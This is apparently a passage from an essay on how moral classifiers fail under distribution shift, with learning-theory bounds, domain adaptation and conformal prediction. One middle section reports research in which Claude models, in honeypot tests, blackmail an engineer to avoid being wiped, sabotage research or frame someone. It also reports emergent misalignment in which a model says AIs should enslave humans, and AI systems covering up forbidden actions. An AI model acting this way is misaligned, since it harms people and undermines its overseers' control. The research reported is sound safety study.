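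In one part of ETHICS, a model must judge whether the narrator of a short story did something clearly wrong. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, answered 90.4% of the ordinary items correctly and 63.4% of the hard ones. Guessing would give about 50%. Across all five parts, the best model's average score was 71.0% on ordinary items and 47.9% on hard ones.

These models are old, and the drop in their scores is partly caused by the filter, which keeps the items that similar models get wrong. The score on the hard set therefore doesn't predict the error in any natural population, but it does show that a classifier can look competent on a random test set and do little better than guessing on a selection of similar stories, even when those stories involve no new technology or culture.

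### Teaching a moral theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach a model a moral theory that it could apply to new dilemmas. They took 680 two-choice dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to determine which action each of three theories favours. Utilitarians judge by outcomes, deontologists by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethicists by what an action shows about a person's character. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier is harmless now but will soon be able to fight again. In Claude's analysis, the utilitarian kills the soldier and the other two refuse.

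An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas in which the theories supported different actions and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the first 119. The model received 3 points for choosing the action that fit its assigned theory and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could receive up to 2 more for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning. They tested it on the last 50 dilemmas, using a prompt that mentioned no theory. Training raised the alignment score from 0.207 to 0.964 for the utilitarian model and from 0.207 to 0.657 for the deontological model. Training for virtue ethics did not raise the score above the untrained model's 0.586.

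An and Du call the 50 test dilemmas out-of-distribution, but their definition requires only that none of them appear in the training set. All 171 dilemmas come from one dataset, have the same two-option format and get their labels from the same model. In learning theory this is a held-out test, and success supports a prediction about more dilemmas from that dataset. Because the test set is the last 50 dilemmas instead of a random 50, it may differ somewhat from the training set if the file is ordered by topic.

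The test also breaks the rule that a model must be fixed before it is scored on held-out data. An and Du report each model's best score from any point in training, measured on those same 50 dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so its final score was lower than 0.657.

An and Du calculate the scores by measuring how often the model picks each theory's actions, then putting the three rates through a softmax, which converts them into shares that add up to 1. The scores are therefore not percentages of right answers, and when the softmax's temperature is small, they exaggerate differences between the rates. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that picks utilitarian actions 40 percentage points more often than each rival theory's actions scores about 0.96. The utilitarian training clearly changed the model's choices, but a gain of 0.757 can come from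 a much smaller change in how often it picks utilitarian actions.

### The same conflict in different words

A moral classifier reads only descriptions of acts, so a familiar conflict described in unfamiliar words is also a distribution shift. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. They had one language model rewrite each post in several ways and asked four others for verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that each kept the moral conflict of the original.

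Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%.

If a retelling keeps the conflict the same, both versions have the same right answer, so at least one verdict is wrong whenever the two differ. The error rates on the two versions therefore add up to at least 24.3%, which means the models are wrong at least 12% of the time on one of them. This calculation needs no moral labels, but it assumes that there is a single right answer and that the retelling doesn't change it. That assumption is open to some doubt because the forum's posters ask whether they are "the asshole", while the first-person retellings end with "Am I at fault?", and a person can be at fault without being an asshole.

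The format of the request mattered even more. van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model explained itself before giving its verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. The verdict was the same in all three formats in only 35.7% of cases. Some of the disagreement is measurement noise, because without instructions the models wrote free-form advice, which the researchers had to sort into five kinds of verdict. Two people sorting by hand agreed on only 66% of the answers. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

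In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that pessimistic studies underestimate models' moral knowledge. They used 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered about 70% of the points in a free analysis, but 83.6% to 89.0% when they wrote such a list themselves. A poor answer may therefore reflect the prompt rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. However, their measure may mostly reward long lists, since LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 86.2% on it, higher than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

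Staff at the nursing homes would enter their cases in whatever format they liked, but a test in one format measures the error rate only for that format.

### Training Claude on reasons

Language models now also act for people, by sending emails and running software. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how moral training carries over from conversation to action in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They used three fictional tests, known as honeypots, in which Claude can pursue a goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, Claude reads in a company's emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of runs.

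Nearly all of Claude's safety training had been ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude therefore mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in fiction. In support of this, they found that it misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to do wrong. The model's rate of wrongdoing fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an added instruction to weigh the ethics of the situation openly, and deleted the instruction before training, so that the model learned from refusals that came with moral reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

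Another training set, called "difficult advice", contained no honeypots, so Claude itself was never tempted. In these conversations, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks Claude what to do. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why one engineer shouldn't make that decision alone, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. This set lowered the honeypot rate by about as much as the large honeypot set did, with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words) instead of 85 million.

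Training on imitations of the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader automated audit, where the model trained on difficult advice did best. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitation honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

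Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is that training on the test probably fixes the symptom but not the underlying problem. The two-labellings argument offers one way this could happen. "Refuse the bait in stories like this one" and "don't wrong people to reach a goal" require the same behaviour in every imitation honeypot, so we can't tell from good behaviour there which rule the model has learned. Training on the advice data favours the broad rule, because the narrow one doesn't help the model answer an engineer's question about a power grid. Training on the test also makes the test less useful, because a low score may then mean only that the model has learned to handle honeypots.

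Another of their experiments indicates that most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers rather than from using training cases unlike the test. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the advice data only lowered the honeypot rate to 19%, even though the scenarios were just as different from the honeypots. The imitation honeypots never went through this rewriting, so the comparison on the audit mixes differences in the situations with differences in the answers.

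The most distant training data Kutasov and colleagues used were synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories about AIs that behave well, rather than conversations. None of the stories was designed around blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models had not fully adopted the constitution, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think.

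### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them all identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values because the later examples fitted more than one set, and the earlier documents influenced which set the models learned. This supports Pope's view that a network acquires much of its inductive bias from data. It also shows that developers can shape that bias on purpose, though they still have to test whether it produces the values they wanted.

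Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant inserts security holes into the code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. One such answer was that AIs should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the training code had the same holes, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on those conversations did not become malicious.

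The two experiments differed in the apparent reason for writing the code. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that the reasons in their transcripts mattered more than the refusals. A plausible explanation is that the models learn what sort of assistant would behave this way, and then behave like that assistant elsewhere. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4o experiment, discusses the hopeful possibility that the effects of narrow training in good behaviour might spread as widely as those of narrow training in bad behaviour.

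There is some evidence for this beyond Claude. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All of these tests measured the failure the training targeted, so they show that a fix for deception, for example, carries over to other tests of deception.

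Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less hopeful overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. The success of the advice data is compatible with this assessment, because Kutasov and colleagues found that data after trying many alternatives, some of which barely worked.

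Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the size of the training set or how well the model fitted it. Training on 10,000 refusals in imitation honeypots had little effect even on behavior in the real honeypots, while training on 6,000 examples of bad code changed a model's answers about the future of humanity.

### From tested shifts to untested ones

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the honeypots, and add that this does not guarantee safety in all possible situations. Even 691 flawless runs, enough for the 1% bound of a held-out test, would support that bound only for the three stories tested. However many runs there are, the test covers only three of the situations in which a model might do harm, and researchers chose all three by hand. The same bound for new situations would require 691 flawless runs, each in a different situation drawn at random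 from those the model will actually meet, and nobody has a list of future situations to draw from.

The experiments are still useful evidence. The advice results make it reasonable to expect that good moral reasoning in chat will improve what a model does with tools, perhaps including untested kinds of tools. That expectation depends on a judgement that the new shift resembles the tested one. The most relevant test for the nursing homes would use their own cases, labelled by people who understand dementia care, but even that would provide little evidence about a treatment introduced the following year.

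A model could pass every blackmail test and still fail in ways that few people would think to check. According to the interview with Evans, his research found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

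## The domain adaptation bound and a moral classifier moved to a new population

The nursing homes that adopted the forum-trained classifier would soon have a log of every description their staff typed in. These descriptions would be unlabelled, but they would show how the new mix of cases differs from the old one. Learning theorists call this unsupervised domain adaptation. An algorithm receives labelled cases from an old population and unlabelled cases from a new one, and it has to perform well on the new one.

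### Two bounds from the mix of cases

A classifier's error in a population is the probability of the event that it gets a case wrong. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. So if the right answers stay the same, the classifier's error in a new population is at most its error in the old one plus the total variation distance between the two. For example, if the old error is 0.01 and the distance is 0.3, the new error is at most 0.31.

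In the nursing homes, the share of cases where the affected person cannot consent rose from 1% to 40%. If nothing else about the mix of cases changed, the distance is 0.39 and the bound is 0.40, which equals the classifier's error there.

If some right answers also change, the bound needs another term, the probability of drawing a case whose answer has changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version that uses twice the total variation distance, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives the version that uses the total variation distance itself.

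Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors see two problems with this bound. First, nobody can estimate the distance accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. Two batches of 10,000 free-text descriptions would have almost no description in common, whether both came from the forum or one came from the homes. Second, irrelevant differences increase the distance. If every entry from the homes starts with a room number, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even for a classifier that ignores room numbers.

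Another simple bound uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose the right answers stay the same and no case is more than w times as probable in the new population as in the old one. This limit also applies to the misjudged cases, so the new error is at most w times the old error. With w = 20, an old error of 0.01 becomes at most 0.2. In the nursing homes w is 40, and the bound is again exactly 0.40.

Because this bound multiplies the old error, a better classifier lowers it. At w = 20, the old error must be at most 0.05% to guarantee a new error of at most 1%. The formula for a finite class then requires about 1.4 million labelled descriptions instead of 70,006, and a held-out test requires about 13,800 forum cases without a mistake. The other bound can't fall below the total variation distance, however good the classifier is. But if the new population produces even one description that the old one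 never does, the likelihood ratio becomes infinite, while the distance may hardly change.

### Importance weighting

An engineer can use importance weighting to estimate the new error itself. Each labelled old case gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio. Suppose a held-out test of 10,000 forum cases includes 100 where the affected person cannot consent, and the classifier is wrong on exactly those. Each of those cases has a weight of 0.40/0.01, or 40, and every other case has a weight of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. The weighted mistakes add up to 4,000 out of 10,000, so the estimated error is 40%. This estimate requires no labelled cases from the homes. Engineers can also use the weights in training and in weighted conformal prediction, which gives sets of answers with a stated error rate.

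The estimate is noisier than you would expect from a test of 10,000 cases, because 100 of them have to represent 40% of the new population. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 10,000 weighted cases give an estimate about as precise as 611 cases drawn directly from the new population would.

Importance weighting also requires overlapping support, which means the old population must be able to produce every case the new one can. If 5% of the homes' entries concern software that speaks in a dead relative's voice, and the forum posts date from 1995, no post can be given more weight to represent those entries. The weighted estimate leaves them out, so the true error could be up to 5 percentage points higher.

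Unlabelled cases can't confirm the remaining assumption, covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that supply identical data to the algorithm, but where weighting greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other.

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes such a pair, in which every rule is a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the line is the risk of an operation, and a rule approves of operating whenever the risk is below its cut-off. In the old population, risks are spread evenly. The panel approves of operating at risks below 0.7 and also at risks above 0.9, where operations are last attempts to save dying patients. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only about those last attempts, 10% of all cases.

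The new population is a ward that performs only last attempts, and the unweighted rule is wrong about all of them. Weighting discards all the old cases with risks below 0.9, so the cut-off moves to 1 and the rule is right every time. In another ward with the same risks, every patient has refused surgery, but the descriptions don't mention it. Operating is wrong in every case there, so the unweighted rule is always right, and weighting makes it always wrong.

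### The bound with λ

The best-known bound in this field does not assume covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every rule h in a hypothesis class H satisfies

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½·d + λ,

where d is the HΔH-divergence between the two populations.

For any two rules in H, there is a set of cases on which they disagree. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all such sets, between a set's probability in one population and its probability in the other. This quantity is never larger than the total variation distance, and it can be much smaller. For example, room numbers have no effect on it if no rule in H uses them.

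The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error of any single rule in H, where a rule's combined error is its error in the old population plus its error in the new one.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule whose errors in the old and new populations have the smallest sum, λ. In the new population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½·d higher than in the old population, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error, plus ½·d, plus the old and new errors of h*, which sum to λ.

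An engineer can estimate the divergence by pooling unlabelled descriptions from both populations and training a classifier to predict which population each came from. The classifier must work by marking the cases on which two rules in H disagree. Suppose the best such classifier mislabels 45% of the forum descriptions and 45% of the nursing-home entries. Half the divergence is then 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the moral classifier's old error is 0.01, and the best joint rule errs on 1% of the forum's cases and 2% of the homes' cases, the bound on the new error is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.14.

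That calculation ignores sampling error in the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for this error, and it is large. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, a million unlabelled descriptions from each population and 99.9% confidence, the allowance adds about 0.22 to the bound.

The choice of H also strongly affects the divergence. Redko and colleagues show two samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the divergence between the same two populations is small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear class. A neural network could probably distinguish nearly every nursing-home entry from a forum post, which would push half the divergence towards 1 and make the bound useless. A small class keeps the divergence low, but it is less likely to contain a rule that works well for both populations, so λ may be higher.

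### Whether one rule fits old and new cases

The nursing homes have data for every part of the bound except λ, which includes an error in the new population. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that estimating λ generally requires labels from the new population, and that no guarantee can avoid λ in the worst case.

For a moral classifier, λ is small only if one rule in H gives the right answers to both the old and the new cases. A description in both populations might read "a woman tells her mother that Dad is at work, although he died last year". On the forum, most people would call this a cruel lie. In a nursing home, many people would find the lie acceptable, because the mother may have dementia and learn of the death as if for the first time whenever somebody tells her. The staff may not mention dementia in the description,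 because nearly all their residents have it. The right answer is then different in the two populations, so any rule gets this description wrong in one of them. If the same set of such descriptions makes up 20% of each population, λ is at least 0.2.

The homes could reduce λ by asking staff to enter the diagnosis, since a rule could then treat the two situations differently. But the diagnosis also makes the two populations easier to tell apart, so the divergence increases if the rules in H can disagree about cases that mention dementia. The bound may therefore be no lower than before, although the homes at least have data on the divergence.

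λ can be large even if morality is the same in both places, because the descriptions may leave out something relevant or H may be too limited to express the right rule. Someone who believes that the same moral principles hold everywhere can reasonably expect a small λ if the descriptions are full and H is rich, but a rich H tends to make the divergence large.

The value of λ also depends on who would label the new cases. If the forum's panel labelled them, λ might be small, because the same people would apply the same views, including any ignorance of dementia care. It might be larger if nurses and residents' families labelled them. The bound does not determine which panel to use, and "new error" has no definite meaning until the homes choose one.

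Collecting new labels just to estimate λ would make little sense. Breitholtz and Johansson observe in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) that finding an upper bound on λ is equivalent to solving the original problem. With 691 labelled nursing-home cases, the homes could test their classifier directly and, if it made no mistakes, get a 1% bound on its error without using the forum data.

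New labels are also useful for training. Ben-David and colleagues work out how much weight an algorithm should give to old and new labelled cases, and find that with enough new cases, training works better without the old ones. The threshold is roughly the VC dimension divided by the square of the total gap between the populations. That gap is half the divergence, plus λ, plus the sampling allowance. For a VC dimension of 100 and a gap of 0.2, the threshold is 2,500 new labels. Using this formula still requires a guess at λ.

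### What unlabelled cases cannot settle

The bound gives a useful guarantee when the divergence and λ are both small. In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. Suppose covariate shift holds, along with only one of the two conditions. Then for any algorithm, and any number of labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, there are populations and a labelling for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more on the new population. The theorems place only mild conditions on H.

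Redko and colleagues give an example with a small divergence and a large λ. The rules are again cut-offs on a line. The old cases lie at odd multiples of a small step and are all unacceptable. The new cases lie at even multiples and are all acceptable. Covariate shift holds trivially because no case belongs to both populations. The divergence is tiny because the cases alternate so finely that no interval is much more probable in one population than in the other. One cut-off fits all the old cases and another fits all the new ones, but λ is close to 1 because no single cut-off does well on both.

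When λ is small but the divergence is large, the two-labellings argument is enough. If two rules in H agree on every old case and disagree on every new one, λ is zero whichever rule is correct, but we cannot tell from the data which one is correct.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the number of old and new cases an algorithm needs grows with the square root of the number of possible cases, even under strong assumptions. They let H contain only two rules, "everything is acceptable" and "everything is unacceptable", and assume that one of them is perfect for the new population, so a single labelled new case would identify it. They also assume covariate shift, zero divergence and a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

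Suppose the old population is half acceptable and half unacceptable cases, and the new population consists of one of these halves. Roughly, the algorithm can tell which half only if some case appears in both the sample from the old population and the sample from the new one. If a case description is any sequence of twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10^60 possible descriptions. To have an 87.5% chance of keeping its error to at most 12.5%, an algorithm would need about 7 × 10^29 descriptions.

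These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that the classifier will fail in the nursing homes. The theorem about two rules treats each description as unrelated to the rest, but real descriptions resemble one another in ways an algorithm can use. The theorems do show that anyone who expects the classifier to succeed is relying on more than covariate shift and a large log of unlabelled entries.

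### Bounds for neural networks

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds for unsupervised domain adaptation. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without new labels, and none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound on data. They chose four bounds that suit neural networks, two from the literature and two they had adapted, and calculated them for networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They built both tasks so that covariate shift and overlapping support held and the likelihood ratio was at most about 11. One bound needed new labels, which they supplied for the comparison.

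All four bounds were vacuous because they exceeded 1, the highest error any classifier can have. Much of the excess came from the size and flexibility of the networks, and in some of the bounds the likelihood ratio multiplied it.

Some of the bounds became informative when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose a prior, the distribution over networks with which the bound compares the trained one. Among the bounds that need no new labels, the one based on importance weighting was the tightest. But Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the weights were exactly right, and the guarantee covers a network drawn at random from a distribution around the trained one, rather than the trained network itself.

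*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives informative bounds for neural networks under a weaker assumption than covariate shift with known weights. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on old cases and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. Suppose the moral classifier errs on 1% of the forum's cases, which are the old ones, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those cases and 25% of the homes' cases. The estimated bound on the moral classifier's error in the homes is 1 + 25 − 2 = 24%. With 10,000 cases from each population and 99.9% confidence, sampling error adds about 4 percentage points to the bound, however large the network is.

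Rosenfeld and Garg assume that, from old cases to new ones, the classifier's disagreement with the right answers rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. The critic is a linear rule applied to the network's internal features, so the assumption is roughly that the right answers in the new population don't depart from the classifier's much more than such a rule could. In experiments on many image datasets, the bound held nearly every time, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that bounding error under distribution shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". The bound's record on images is only weak evidence about moral questions, where a single omitted fact, such as a refusal of surgery, can reverse the right answer.

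### Learning from several populations

Another approach is to collect labelled cases from several populations and look for features that have the same connection to the right answer in all of them. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, mention a network that learned to tell cows from camels by the background, since cows usually stand on green pasture. The animal's shape is an invariant feature and the background is a spurious one. A moral classifier could similarly learn to associate weddings with bad behaviour, when the behaviour in those posts was bad because somebody broke a promise.

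Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that looks for a representation of the cases that makes the same predictor best in every training population. It has a strong guarantee for linear regression, where the answer is a number, such as a severity score, that depends on a weighted sum of features. With d features and more than 2d suitably varied training populations, the learned predictor also works in new populations, even if the features take values far outside their range in training. With 768 features, the size of the representation in some small language models, the guarantee requires more than 1,536 separately labelled populations.

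The guarantee does not extend to yes-or-no verdicts. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success at linear classification if the invariant features take values in new populations that they never took in training. Several boundaries between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" then fit the old cases but classify the new ones differently.

Invariant risk minimisation can also fail when the invariant features stay within the values seen in training but a spurious feature does not. Suppose an action is wrong exactly when somebody breaks a promise, and in every training population broken promises usually come with an angry tone. A rule that gives broken promises a weight of 1 and anger a weight of 0.9 makes no mistakes in any of these populations, and adding more populations like them doesn't help. But the rule will fail on a post far angrier than any in training. Ahuja and colleagues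 show that, under suitable conditions, also requiring the representation to carry as little information as possible can fix the problem.

All of this assumes that the connection between the invariant features and the right answer is the same in every population, including those nobody has sampled. Success in a hundred past populations cannot guarantee this for the next one. The nursing homes may contain an exception to "lying to your mother is wrong" that did not occur in any earlier population.

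Some methods instead use unlabelled new cases and train a network to represent old and new cases so similarly that nobody can tell them apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives a simple counterexample showing that this does not guarantee a low error on new cases, even when the error on old cases is also low. For instance, if the network discards every sign of age and illness, the daughter who says that Dad is at work looks the same on the forum and in the home, which lowers the divergence but raises λ.

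### Learners that may decline

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) allows a learner to decline to produce a classifier. The learner receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and it either rejects the new population or accepts it and outputs a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it outputs has low error on the new population, regardless of the mix of cases there. The learner must also accept, with high probability, whenever the old and new mixes are identical.

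One of their methods addresses the two-labellings argument almost directly. The learner considers all the rules in H that nearly fit the old data and finds the region where they disagree. If very few new cases fall in that region, the rules agree on almost all new cases, so it hardly matters which is correct, and the learner accepts. Otherwise it rejects. Another method compares the two populations' averages of the features and of products of a few features.

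The assumptions here concern the old population and the class of rules. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for decision trees and for rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, provided that the features in the old population follow a bell curve or behave like independent coin flips. Descriptions from an advice forum do neither. If no rule fits both populations perfectly, the guaranteed error also includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid a term of that order.

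Testable learning is much harder for some natural classes of rules. A rule over yes-or-no features is monotone if adding a feature can change the answer in only one direction. A moral rule might be monotone, so that adding a lie or an injury could make an acceptable action unacceptable but never the reverse. Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning of monotone rules takes time exponential in the number of features, while for ordinary learning the exponent grows only about as fast as the square root of that number.

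Their definition also allows a learner to reject every new population that differs at all from the old one, and a learner that did so would be useless to the nursing homes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses this with testers that must accept when two distributions are moderately close in total variation distance. In a related framework, the learner declines individual cases instead of the whole population. This would suit the homes better, since staff could discuss those cases themselves, but the general methods require solving problems that researchers believe are hard even for simple classes of rules.

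Stavropoulos has since improved the guarantee for situations where no rule is perfect. The standard bound on the new error after acceptance was the sum of λ, the lowest old error of any rule in H, and a small ε. Stavropoulos removes the lowest old error from that sum. If the best rule for the forum gets 5% of its cases wrong and λ is 0.12, the bound falls from 0.17 to 0.12, ignoring ε.

The new learner looks for a rule h whose rate of disagreement with each rule f in H on new cases is at most f's error rate on old cases plus ε. Checking this requires no labels for the new cases. Now let f be the best joint rule, the one with the smallest sum of error rates on old and new cases, and call that sum λ. The error rate of h on new cases is at most f's error rate on new cases plus the rate at which h and f disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most f's error rate on old cases plus ε, so h's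 error rate on new cases is at most λ + ε.

The nursing homes would still have to judge whether λ is small. If their log contained exactly the same mix of descriptions as the forum, and the diagnosis were missing from every entry, the learner would have to accept the log with high probability, no matter how many of the right answers had changed. The homes would also need to recheck the mix later, since staff who know the classifier's verdicts may change what they do and what they type in.

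## Conformal prediction and a set of verdicts with a stated error rate

The nursing homes may accept a classifier that leaves some decisions to staff, as long as they know how often it will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of answers, with a stated probability that the set contains the right one. For the moral classifier, the set can contain "acceptable", "unacceptable" or both. When it contains both, staff can decide for themselves. The method works with any trained classifier, and the size of a neural network does not weaken the guarantee.

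### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs a trained classifier and a set of calibration cases, which are labelled cases not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it for a classifier that gives a probability to each possible answer.

The engineer chooses a score that measures how badly a verdict fits a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives that verdict. If the classifier gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8, the score of that verdict is 0.2. The engineer computes the score of the panel's verdict for each of n calibration cases and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of at most α, the threshold is the score whose position in the list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to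 a whole number. The set for a new case contains every verdict whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 20% of the cases and this score is 0.7. The set then includes every verdict to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.3. If a description's two verdicts have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the set contains only the first, and if they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it contains both.

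To see why this works, suppose the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases and we could compute the score of its right verdict. The order in which the cases arrived carries no information, so when we add this score to the 999 calibration scores, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the threshold and the set contains the right verdict.

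A set's coverage is the probability that it contains the right answer. The same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α for any n, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. Nine calibration cases are enough for 90% coverage. With fewer, the required position lies past the end of the list, so the set always contains both verdicts.

The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, but a bad one makes the sets useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of answers, just large enough to reach the stated coverage. The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration cases, about 95% of samples give a true coverage between 88% and 92%.

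Single verdicts can be wrong more than 10% of the time even with 90% coverage, which staff might misread as a guarantee about single verdicts. If a quarter of the sets contain both verdicts, those sets are always correct, so all the errors fall on the other three quarters, where single verdicts are wrong about 13% of the time. If a classifier errs on only 1% of cases, α = 0.1 makes the threshold so strict that at least 9% of cases get an empty set. No set would contain both verdicts unless the engineer chose an α below 1%.

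### What "distribution-free" means

Like the PAC bound, this guarantee is distribution-free. It holds for any distribution under which the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that "distribution-free" is "not to be confused with robustness to distribution shift". If the classifier tends to give the right verdict a low probability when the affected person cannot consent, a nursing-home case is more likely than a forum case to have one of the highest scores. Its rank is then no longer equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, so the proof fails at that step.

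### Coverage for a rare kind of dilemma

Like the error in the PAC bound, coverage is an average, so it can be high even when the sets always fail on one kind of case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. If the sets miss the right verdict in the 1% of forum cases where the affected person cannot consent, and contain it in 90.9% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee allows the sets to miss the right verdict every time for any kind of dilemma that makes up no more than 10% of cases.

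A natural goal is 90% coverage for each individual description. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that no method can usefully provide this if it has to work for every distribution. Suppose the forum never produces a particular description, and pick either verdict. Another source could behave exactly like the forum except that, once in a billion cases, it produces that description with that verdict as the right answer. Under this source, the method must include the verdict in its set for that description at least 90% of the time. But 999 calibration cases from this source have less than a one in a million chance of containing the description, so they are almost always indistinguishable from forum cases. The method therefore has to include the verdict almost as often when the data come from the forum.

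The same holds for the opposite verdict, and the planted case can be as rare as we like. So for every description, each verdict must appear in the set at least 90% of the time, and therefore both appear together at least 80% of the time. A method that ignored the description, giving both verdicts 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, would be about as informative. The theorem strictly applies when no single description has positive probability, but it should very nearly hold for free text, where almost every description is unique.

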